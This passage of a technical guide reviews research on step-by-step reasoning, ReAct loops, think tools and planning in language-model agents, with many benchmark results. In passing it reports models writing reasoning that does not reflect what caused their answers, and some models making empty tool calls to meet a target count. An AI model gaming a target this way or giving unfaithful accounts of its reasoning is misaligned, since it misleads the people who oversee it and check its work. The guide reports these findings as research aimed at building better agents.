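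The comparison with people is only a rough guide. On one of the other three tasks, spotting contradictions, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences. It made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water, and it usually helped with choosing among apartments described by 80 features each. Because Liu and colleagues looked for tasks where such reasoning might hurt performance, their results also don't show how common those tasks are in ordinary use.

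The models date from 2024, but built-in reasoning still gives uneven results in 2026. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, found that Qwen3.6-27B did better with its reasoning mode off when the prompt contained one example. For Gemma4-31B, the mode made almost no difference on four tasks that the model nearly always solved. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, longer reasoning helped where the answer depended on what a speaker meant. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and on some about simple physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls.

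### Worked examples and larger problems

A worked example could teach a model a procedure or just give it a form to copy. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tried to tell these apart with Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a solver moves blocks one at a time to reach a target arrangement. In their simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems had up to 20.

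GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems without any examples and 59.3% with examples written for exactly this kind of problem. But accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller, even though the procedure is the same at any height. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns and had not learned the procedure.

They also conclude that the gains require very specific examples, but their own figures fit this conclusion less well. GPT-4 reached 51.3% with examples of a procedure that works for every Blocksworld problem. With Claude 3 Opus, this general procedure beat the specific one, 37.1% to 24.5%. The failure on taller stacks is better evidence for their view, as is a coin-flip task on which GPT-4-Turbo scored 98.9% after examples with correct working and 96.8% after examples with incorrect working.

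Another of their tests used long arithmetic expressions made up of one-digit operations. Five models each got all 118 possible operations right when asked about them one at a time, yet GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions. The team infers that the failures can't come from small errors adding up. That inference seems too quick, because a model may know what 3 + 4 is and still pick the wrong pair of numbers out of a long expression, and such errors would add up.

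Newer reasoning models handle far larger planning problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly generated planning tasks, while the best conventional planning program solved 234 and GPT-3.5 solved none. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules of Blocksworld and a single solved problem, with no explanation of the method. The model found the shortest possible plan for some problems that required arranging over 100 blocks in a set order.

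Two tests with disguised planning problems suggest that step-by-step reasoning does more than imitate training data, which is how *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes it. Bohnet and colleagues rewrote Blocksworld as an abstract problem about graphs, with no mention of blocks or stacking, and Gemini 3 Pro still found optimal plans. Corrêa found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse when meaningless labels replaced the words in the task descriptions, but remained competitive with the best planning programs.

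Familiarity still helps. In the graph version, failures began at around 90 goal blocks, earlier than in the original. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each starting tower, which breaks the usual method of clearing and stacking, the model still solved about 58% of the problems, but its plans were 25 to 35% longer than necessary. The model seems to have learned a general procedure for the common case and something cruder for the rest. One can still call that imitation, but a learned procedure that works on disguised problems is much more useful than a memorized solution, and calling it imitation does little to help predict where the model will fail.

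### How much the request adds to newer models

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times per prompt. One prompt ended with "Think step by step", and another told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking.

Among the five models without built-in reasoning, asking for steps raised average accuracy most for Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 13.5 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 11.7. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4 points was not significant. The three reasoning models benefited less: o3-mini gained 2.9 points, o4-mini gained 3.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. Asking for steps increased response time by 20 to 80% (about 10 to 20 seconds) for the reasoning models and by 35 to 600% for the others.

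Even the larger gains come partly from comparing against a prompt that told the model not to think, which can hold it back. When Meincke and colleagues asked the questions without that instruction or a prescribed answer format, the models in most cases wrote out some working anyway. Asking for step-by-step reasoning will therefore usually produce smaller gains than these for developers whose prompts don't forbid reasoning.

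Asking for steps also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 runs fell by 17.2 points, but it rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sampling a longer text creates more chances for an error, which may be why a model sometimes missed questions that it otherwise answered reliably.

Turning off a model's built-in reasoning is a bigger change than leaving a phrase out of the prompt. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) measured the effect of reasoning on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Reasoning added 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. GPT-5's gain, though small in points, removed about half of its remaining errors. For Opus 4, reasoning added 3.9 points in logical reasoning but only 0.2 in reading comprehension. Sprague and colleagues had found a similar division with older models and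 prompts.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K. They gave each model the question alone, the question with "Let's think step by step", and the question with worked examples from the benchmark's training set. They also tried examples that each model had written itself after that phrase, keeping only those with correct answers. The table gives accuracy in percent and, for both kinds of example, shows the best score among the settings they tried.

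| Model | Human-written examples | Bare question | "Let's think step by step" | Model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 74.2 | 83.8 | 86.1 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.6 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.3 | 67.3 | 81.4 | 84.4 |

Llama often gave an answer before any working, and the phrase asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 14 points. Mathstral, a model trained specifically for mathematics, scored almost ten points lower when it had human solutions to imitate. Pushkin and colleagues think human examples distract a model that already has its own way of writing solutions, because it has to copy an unfamiliar style and format. Models scored better with their own examples, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the human solutions may have been shorter, so a model that copied them did less working.

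A new method that brought Mathstral to 84% would seem to gain ten points over the customary worked examples, even though the model does at least as well when given only the question. The scoring program could also mislead. With one human-written example, Qwen scored 3.0% when the program searched for the benchmark's answer marker, because 96.5% of the outputs didn't contain a valid answer in that form. The same solutions scored 86.9% when a second prompt asked for the final number. When scored by the marker, accuracy rose from 3.0% with one example to 81.1% with sixteen, so an experimenter who relied on it might have concluded that more examples improve reasoning.

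All three models are old and small by current standards, with seven or eight billion parameters, and GSM8K is an easy benchmark. The results are good evidence that worked examples can become a handicap, but they don't show how large the effect is in today's leading models.

### Skipping the exploratory reasoning

Reasoning models typically explore a problem at length, trying and abandoning ideas, before they write up a solution. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, tested whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B needs this exploration. They filled in that part of the model's output themselves with one sentence saying that the thinking was finished. The model then went straight to the solution but still wrote it step by step, so its ordinary chain of thought remained.

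With a limit of 700 tokens, this shortcut scored 51.3% on problems from AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, against 28.9% for full reasoning. At the limit, the software stopped the model and made it answer. The result therefore mostly shows that a small number of tokens is more useful for writing a solution than for exploration the model can't finish. At around 3,500 tokens, full reasoning did better on single attempts.

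When the model was allowed several attempts, the shortcut matched full reasoning and often outperformed it at the same budget. In formal theorem proving, where a program can check each proof and select a correct one, several short attempts outperformed full reasoning in a seventh of the time and with a quarter of the tokens.

### Whether the steps show why the model answered

In arithmetic, the steps contribute to the answer, since Wei and colleagues found no gain when the reasoning came after it. A model can also write steps that only justify an answer it has already given. Pushkin and colleagues show Llama doing this on a problem about mixing drinks. It first answered 16 litres, then worked out the correct figure of 15, but kept writing until it had returned to 16.

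The reasoning a model writes may contribute to its answer but leave out part of what caused that answer. Stechly and colleagues cite work by Turpin and others on prompts in which the answer to every example is option A. The model becomes more likely to choose A, but its reasoning doesn't mention the pattern.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) studied such cues by estimating how much each written reasoning step changed the model's chance of reaching its answer. On 100 moral judgements, a cue in the prompt led Qwen3-1.7B to write reasoning in which, most of the time, no step changed that chance appreciably. The cue seems to have largely settled the answer before the reasoning began. Qwen3-1.7B is very small, and larger models may behave differently.

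A developer can use an agent's written steps to find errors, but should check them against other evidence. If an airline agent writes that it declined a change because the fare is basic economy, the booking record can confirm the fare but not that it was the reason for the decision.

### When to ask for steps

A developer should first try the question without asking for reasoning. If the model already works through the problem, or is a reasoning model, adding "think step by step" will probably do little except take more time. Asking for steps is worthwhile when the model answers immediately and the task needs several operations that build on one another, such as a calculation or a check against several conditions. The prompt should then ask for the reasoning before the answer. If software can do the calculation, it is better to use the software.

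It makes sense to try a one-sentence request for step-by-step reasoning before adding worked examples, and to keep the examples only if they improve results on the developer's own tasks. For recognizing a face, matching a pattern with many exceptions or looking up a stored fact, a direct answer or a low reasoning setting is the better starting point. If the agent has to be right every time, the developer should compare how many tasks it solves on every one of several runs, with and without step-by-step reasoning, because the reasoning can raise the average score while making individual answers less reliable.

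## Reasoning between actions

Each tool call gives an agent new information, so the reasoning it wrote at the start of a task may be out of date by the fifth step. Reasoning again before each action lets the agent take that information into account. In 2022 a prompt had to ask for this, but developers now train many models to do it unprompted.

### The ReAct loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the method its usual form. They added a thought to the actions an agent can take. A thought is free text that changes nothing outside the prompt and returns no result. The scaffold appends it to the history, where it can influence the next action. The agent writes a thought, acts, reads the resulting observation and repeats until it finishes or runs out of steps.

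The model picks up this format from examples in which a person solved a task and typed out their thoughts along the way. The shortened example below comes from ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The task is to put a spray bottle on the toilet.

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| The bottle is probably in a cabinet or on the countertop, so start with cabinet 1 | Go to cabinet 1 | A cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle |
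| None | Open cabinet 2 | A candle and a spray bottle |
| That is the bottle, so take it | Take the spray bottle | The agent holds the bottle |
| Now put it on the toilet | Go to the toilet and put the bottle on it | Task complete |

Yao and colleagues used Google's PaLM-540B to compare ReAct with an action-only baseline, which had the same tools and the same examples with the thoughts removed. On ALFWorld, ReAct solved 71% of 134 games with the best of its six prompts, and the baseline solved 45% with its best prompt. ReAct averaged 57% across the six prompts. On WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description, ReAct succeeded 40.0% of the time and the baseline 30.1%.

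The thoughts added much less in question answering. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct scored 27.4% and the action-only agent 25.7%. Chain-of-thought prompting without access to Wikipedia did better than both, at 29.4%. On FEVER, a test of whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct scored 60.9%, the action-only agent 58.9% and chain-of-thought prompting 56.3%.

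The team also read a sample of the HotpotQA failures. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures with chain-of-thought prompting and none of those with ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, often loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful.

### Changing the thoughts and the examples

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) kept the loop and rewrote the examples. In one variant, they moved all the thoughts to the start of each example. In another, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. They also tried examples from a different household task. A later version of the paper, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati,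 2025), added the action-only baseline. The ALFWorld success rates in the table come from that version and are in percent.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Both examples from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
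| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

Success rates collapsed for every model only when the examples showed a different task from the one being tested, so Verma and colleagues credit ReAct's performance to the similarity between the examples and the task. Even small differences could matter. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to place one object and the task was to place two.

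These results show that the agents needed closely matched examples, but not that similarity produced the original gain, because the action-only prompts in the 2022 experiment used the same examples. The claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters doesn't fit Claude 3 Opus, since placebo thoughts cut its success rate almost in half. The comparison between prompts with and without thoughts is stronger evidence against ReAct. Thoughts helped two of the models and hurt the other two, lowering GPT-4's score by 43 points. GPT-4 and Opus played only 60 games each, so each of their scores is uncertain by about 12 points either way, which is too little to explain GPT-4's loss.

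Output format also affected the scores. GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it wrote explanations before its commands, and the game's software couldn't read the commands. Some of the collapse with unrelated examples may have a similar cause, since the examples also teach the game's commands. But this can't explain all of it, because GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 18% to zero on placing tasks when its examples showed heating tasks, which also involve placing an object.

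The experiments are weak evidence about current models. None of the models tested was a reasoning model, and today's agents usually get tool descriptions and written instructions instead of two solved games. Every model also scored 8% or less on WebShop with every prompt in the later version. In *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), six recent models running a ReAct-style loop scored between 36% and 53% on that benchmark.

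### Anthropic's "think" tool

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that turns the thought into a tool call. The developer defines a tool named "think" with a single text field and describes it as fetching no information and changing no data. Willison (2025) points out in *The "think" tool* that the tool does nothing at all. When the model calls it, the scaffold has nothing to run, and the thought becomes part of the prompt.

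Extended thinking, the built-in reasoning mode of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took place before the model began its response. The tool added a way for the model to stop partway through and consider a result it had just received.

On the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, giving the model both the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about airline requests raised the success rate from 0.370 to 0.570. The tool alone gave a far smaller gain, about the same as extended thinking alone. On the retail part, which has an easier policy, the tool alone raised the success rate from 0.783 to 0.812. The improvements persisted for k up to five under pass^k, which counts a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed.

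Most of the 20-point airline gain appeared only when the prompt included the examples. Anthropic didn't report a run with the examples but without the tool, so we can't tell how much the examples would have helped on their own. It advises writing examples that show how to break down instructions, handle common requests and check that no information is missing. An agent without the tool could follow the same procedure. The procedure would need rewriting for another company's rules, but the tool, which gives the agent space to think, would not.

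The evidence for the space alone is weaker. The retail gain is only 2.9 points, and reliably detecting a gain that small would take a very large set of tasks. On SWE-bench, a set of real software issues from open-source projects, average performance was 1.6% higher across 30 runs with the tool than across 144 runs without it. That difference is statistically clear, but only for those issues.

A similar scratchpad gave a larger gain in an agent for ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that removing the scratchpad lowered the score from 57.5% to 51.75% and cut the cost by 32%. The comparison was not at equal cost, which would have required spending the savings on more attempts.

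Anthropic later added a notice to its article recommending extended thinking instead of the tool in most cases, because the built-in mode had improved. Results with another recent model also suggest that prompting adds little to built-in reasoning. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, which already reasoned before acting, either a think tool or a prompt asking for occasional thoughts. Success rose or fell by less than four points on each of four benchmarks.

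An agent may also leave its private reasoning out of its reply to the customer. For example, an airline agent may work out why a ticket can't be changed but not include the reason in its reply. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) compared four levels of think-tool use in customer-service agents and found that more thinking did not reliably improve performance. In several settings, the replies got shorter.

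### Reasoning at the moment of action

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested whether an agent benefits from reasoning afresh or from having its earlier reasoning in the prompt. The agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a message announced that a file's lock had switched but didn't give its new state. The agent had to work out the new state from the history, which stayed in the prompt throughout.

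Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete files targeted locked ones. With reasoning before each command, the rate fell to about 2%, even when the scaffold deleted that reasoning before the next turn. Neither dots filling the same space nor an accurate table of every file's state reproduced the benefit. The content of the reasoning clearly mattered here, perhaps because the agent had to work out whether a file was locked, whereas an ALFWorld agent can usually read what it needs in the latest observation.

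Old notes can even do harm. In 75 test cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then a message announced that this had changed. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 31 cases, compared with 10 when the scaffold had removed its notes. Fresh reasoning only partly helped, reducing the 31 cases to 21. However, in longer, sixteen-turn episodes where the agent also reasoned at each step, keeping all the earlier reasoning lowered the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

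Some reasoning models now alternate between reasoning and tool calls without being prompted to, a pattern developers call interleaved thinking. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that a model trained to do this did worse when the scaffold removed its earlier reasoning, especially in long searches and software engineering. Developers should therefore check what their scaffold keeps, because the standard chat format for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 drops reasoning from earlier turns by default.

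Reasoning before every action is often unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues deleted all the reasoning after a certain turn from successful runs and checked whether the model still chose the same actions. One turn's reasoning was sometimes enough for only the next action and sometimes for several. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B to skip reasoning whose removal hardly changed the probability of the recorded actions. This cut reasoning tokens by 32 to 80% compared with ordinary training, while success rates stayed within 1.4 points of those from ordinary training. The trained model skipped reasoning on 70% of turns in simulated science experiments but on only 6% when answering questions by searching, probably because each search result is new text to interpret.

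### Reasoning too much and acting too soon

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. An agent may plan at length and do little, issue several actions that depend on one another without waiting for results, or end a task because it predicts the outcome instead of checking it. A language model scored about 3,900 coding runs for these patterns on a scale from 0 to 10, without being told whether the code worked. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores solved fewer issues.

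Overthinking is different from reasoning for a long time. OpenAI's o1 had a slightly higher overthinking score at low reasoning effort (2.8) than at high effort (2.4). The interface mattered more than the effort setting. When o1 at high effort could call tools through its built-in format instead of writing the calls as text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Overthinking correlates with failure but doesn't necessarily cause it, because an agent that is stuck on a hard problem may start planning at length.

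Cuadron and colleagues also ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the run with the lower overthinking score. This method solved 27.3% of issues for $800, compared with 21.0% for a single low-effort run and 29.1% for a single high-effort run, which cost $1,400. The gain over the single low-effort run came from selecting between attempts, not from a change in how the model reasoned.

Newer models can have the opposite problem. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 54% of data-analysis tasks without using a tool, although it was prompted to compute the answers from the data. It was more than twice as accurate when it used tools. More reasoning didn't reliably fix the problem, but a multi-agent setup that required evidence did.

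*From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents whose actions have serious consequences. The agents judged proposed actions well, but when they had to investigate for themselves, they often acted before they had finished. Some acted even when the experimenters withheld the decisive evidence.

### When to add a pause

Pausing to reason is most useful when the agent must combine a new result with earlier ones or check it against several rules, and before an action that is hard to undo. Before changing a booking, for example, an airline agent could list the fare rule, the time of purchase and the insurance status, and say which tool result each fact came from. In coding, the best time to pause may be before the first edit. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) located the decisive wrong step in 47 runs. In 35 of them, that step came at or before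 the first edit, usually while the agent was reading files.

The trace can show that a pause to reason is missing when the agent breaks a rule in its prompt, relies on a fact that a later result has changed, or answers without looking anything up. Repeated identical calls are harder to interpret because ReAct agents repeated their thoughts as well. Limiting repeated calls is a more direct fix for this than adding more reasoning.

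If an agent's thoughts only restate the last result or announce an obvious next call, they probably use extra tokens without improving its actions. A developer can check this by deleting the reasoning before a step in a recorded run and sampling the next action several times. If the action rarely changes, the agent probably doesn't need to reason before that step.

In other traces, reasoning makes the agent perform worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that made a calculation error in its reasoning and never called the code tool, which it used correctly with thinking off. In another case, the model concluded that a document was unavailable before trying to open it. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for using tools under constraints, found that thinking mode helped most models but not Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. *How Foundational Skills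 Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) found that, in physical tasks, thinking before each action improved planning but lowered success in alignment and navigation.

With a current reasoning model, it makes sense to start with its built-in reasoning and add a written procedure for the domain before trying a think tool. An agent that reasons too much needs to be prompted to use its tools, but the wording that works differs between models. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), a target such as 50 or more tool calls made Claude models use their tools more, while Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls to reach the number. A request for specific evidence is harder to satisfy with empty calls. Limiting the reasoning is another option, but *DeepTool* (2026) found that a very small token allowance per step could give worse results than no reasoning at all,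 especially on harder tasks.

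## Planning before acting

In a planning method, the model writes down several steps before the agent takes the first one. This can keep the agent from taking an early action that blocks a later one, which may happen if it chooses only one step at a time. But the model writes the plan before the results of those actions are available, so the plan can be wrong, and planning methods differ mainly in what happens when it is.

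### Four planning procedures

The simplest methods prompt for the plan and the solution together. Plan-and-Solve prompting, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to devise a plan and then carry it out. In least-to-most prompting, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model splits the problem into simpler questions and then answers them in order, with its earlier answers in the prompt each time. The original version uses several calls, but one prompt can cover both stages. Both methods are close to chain-of-thought prompting and add no new information.

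The second procedure separates planning from execution. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project. A planner, which is one call to a model, writes two steps: open the list of contributors, then find and follow the top one. An executor, which may be the same model or another, turns each step into clicks and typing.

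In the third procedure, the planner writes a new plan after every action, using the current page and the earlier plans and actions. Once the agent has opened the list of contributors, the new plan can give the top contributor's name, which the first plan could not.

The fourth procedure searches over partial solutions. The model proposes several next steps and scores the partial solution each would produce. The scaffold drops the lowest-scoring ones and continues from the rest.

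| Procedure | Model calls for a task of T actions | If the plan is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and solution in one answer | 1 | The model may notice while writing the solution |
| Plan, then execution | T + 1 | The executor follows it anyway or improvises |
| New plan after every action | 2T | The planner can correct it at the next step |
| Search over partial solutions | Often hundreds | The search continues from another partial solution |

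### Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search method of this kind and tested it on the Game of 24. The player must make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

The model first proposes several opening operations and lists the numbers each would leave. For example, 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then labels each proposal "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" according to whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. It labels each proposal three times to reduce noise. The scaffold keeps the five highest-scoring proposals and prompts the model for the next operation from each. From 4, 4 and 10, the model might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24.

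*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) counts about 70 partial solutions per game and four model calls for each, one to propose it and three to score it, or 280 calls in total. The true number may be closer to 220, because a single call proposes several operations. The search then needs about 210 calls for scoring and only 11 for proposals, one for the starting numbers and five at each of the two later steps.

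With GPT-4, this search solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games. Chain-of-thought prompting solved 4.0%, and a vote over 100 such answers solved 9.0%. Voting is a weak baseline here because the model is usually wrong and a program can easily check whether an equation equals 24. A better baseline counts a game as solved if at least one of the 100 answers is correct, which gives 49%. Those 100 answers took 6,700 generated tokens and cost $0.47 per game, while the search took 5,500 tokens and cost $0.74. For $0.74, the baseline could have made about 57 more attempts, but those probably wouldn't have closed the 25-point gap. So this gain, unlike many others, doesn't seem to come only from spending more.

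The search helped because early mistakes were common and later steps could not fix them. In about 60% of the chain-of-thought answers, the first operation made it impossible to reach 24. A chain-of-thought answer continues from that operation, while the search can drop it after a few model calls that use little compute.

Scoring is easy because it depends only on the remaining numbers. For example, 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, and 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach it, whatever the earlier steps were. The scores also needed to be only roughly right. When Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 to propose steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 to score them, the success rate fell only to 64%. With the roles reversed, it was 31%.

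In their crossword experiment, where scoring was harder, GPT-4 sometimes judged a correct partial solution impossible because it didn't recognize a rare word, and the scaffold then pruned that solution. The full method solved 4 of 20 crosswords. Without pruning, the search found the correct solution in 4 crosswords, 3 of which the full method had missed, but it usually failed to pick that solution as its final answer. Pruning still helped on average, raising the share of correct words from 41.5% to 60%.

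Many agent tasks are harder to search than the Game of 24, where a model can evaluate partial solutions and return to earlier ones. A half-finished change to a program may not run, so the agent can't test it yet. An airline agent that has found a cheap first flight can't tell whether the connection has seats until it checks. After sending an email or cancelling a ticket, an agent can't return to the earlier state.

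The puzzle can also be solved without a language model. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) estimates that four numbers allow nearly 13,000 expressions, which an ordinary program can try in a moment. On more typical questions, where GPT-4 already did well, a simpler version of the search raised accuracy from 86% to 90% on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. Each test had 100 questions, so gains this small could be due to chance.

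### Whether language models plan or recall plans

Search methods assume that the model can propose sensible steps. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models encode a great deal of knowledge about what plans contain but can't assemble the parts into a plan that works. For example, a model can easily list the steps for a wedding, but two of them may conflict, and nobody will notice unless someone carries them out.

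Their main evidence came from PlanBench, a benchmark in which a program checks every plan against formal rules. It includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 210 of them and Claude 3 Opus solved 356. In a second version, the experimenters renamed the actions and relations but kept the problems the same, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program. GPT-4 then solved one problem and Claude 3 Opus solved none. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were retrieving approximate matches for plans they had seen. Some of the same researchers had also found that worked examples stopped helping as the stacks grew taller.

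One proposal pairs the model with external verifiers. The model drafts a plan and a program checks it, for example by simulating each action. The program returns any errors to the model, which tries again until a draft passes. Every plan that passes is correct by the verifier's rules, however unreliable the model is. But whether the loop ever finds a plan still depends on the model, and someone has to write the verifier. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) explains that the model shouldn't do the checking itself because it accepts some bad plans and rejects some good ones.

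Reasoning models soon weakened the case against planning. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the same 600 problems. It solved 97.8% with the ordinary names, 52.8% with the changed names and 37.3% with random strings as names. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%. It recognized 27 of 100 impossible problems as impossible and wrote plans for most of the others. A conventional planner solved all 600 problems in about an eighth of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds or more.

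By 2026, the best models rivalled conventional planners on much larger problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Corrêa's full results also show how much each model depended on familiar names, because a second version of the tasks replaced all the names with random strings. The models had no tools, and a program checked their plans. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

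| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have recognized some of the disguised puzzles. In its written reasoning, it often identified four of the eight types, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, but it never identified the other four. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the types it identified and from 141 to 134 on the others. This is hard to explain as recall of stored plans, because the disguise should then have hurt it more on the types it didn't identify.

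Names still matter for models without built-in reasoning. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave the older Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced. The model solved 27 with the original names and 16 with all of them replaced. The additional failures came from malformed actions and from actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. So part of the problem may be that the model misreads unfamiliar rules, rather than that it can't plan. This is a reason for developers to give tools and fields meaningful names.

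The claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date, but the argument for external verifiers still holds. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on almost a third of the tasks with ordinary names, and nothing in a model's output guarantees that a plan is valid. Formal tools help more when a model has more room to improve. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a system in which models translate a problem into a formal language and a planning program solves it. On four PlanBench datasets, the system greatly improved GPT-5.4's results and raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6%. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without it.

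### Explicit plans in web and coding tasks

In PlanBench, the prompt contains every relevant fact and each action has a known effect, but a web agent has to discover much of what it needs along the way. Erdogan and colleagues tested planners on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. Their planner and executor were both versions of Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives success rates in percent for an executor without extra training and for one they trained on web tasks.

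| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 37.0 |
| Untrained, one plan at the start | 14.2 | 23.6 |
| Trained, one plan at the start | 29.6 | 43.6 |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.2 | 53.9 |

Only the untrained planner with the untrained executor tests prompting alone, and its gain of about four points is too small to be reliable on 165 tasks. With the trained executor, the untrained planner lowered success by 13 points. Erdogan and colleagues attribute this to plans that didn't fit the websites and confused the executor. The comparison is imperfect because they had trained the executor in the top row to work without plans. Still, adding a planner may do harm when the agent knows its environment better than the planner does.

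Replanning after every action added 10 to 15 points. Some of this gain may have come from the extra training examples the planner received for replanning, rather than from the new information on each page. The failures with fixed plans suggest that the new information did help, though. With one plan made at the start, the agent did well on predictable tasks such as sorting a table or posting a comment. It struggled when the next step depended on what a page contained, as in finding the most recent pending order. If a search returned nothing, the executor might keep following a plan that assumed a result.

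Li and colleagues tested a planner and an executor built on the same seven-billion-parameter model. With built-in reasoning off, the plan raised the share of short programming problems solved on HumanEval from 84.1% to 92.7%. Turning on built-in reasoning without a separate planner raised it to 95.7%. The plan lowered accuracy on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge from 86.9% to 79.4%, perhaps because such questions have few steps to plan. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems, the plan raised accuracy by 1.7 points with reasoning off and lowered it by 1.4 points with reasoning on.

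Each HumanEval problem involves writing a single function, so these results provide little evidence about agents that have to navigate a large codebase. They do suggest that an explicit plan partly duplicates what a reasoning model already does.

### How often to make a new plan

Making a new plan at every step costs more and can make an agent's behaviour less consistent. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe the decision as a comparison of benefits and costs. Let V(p) be the reward the agent can expect from now on if it follows plan p. A new plan is worthwhile when

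E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)] > cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability

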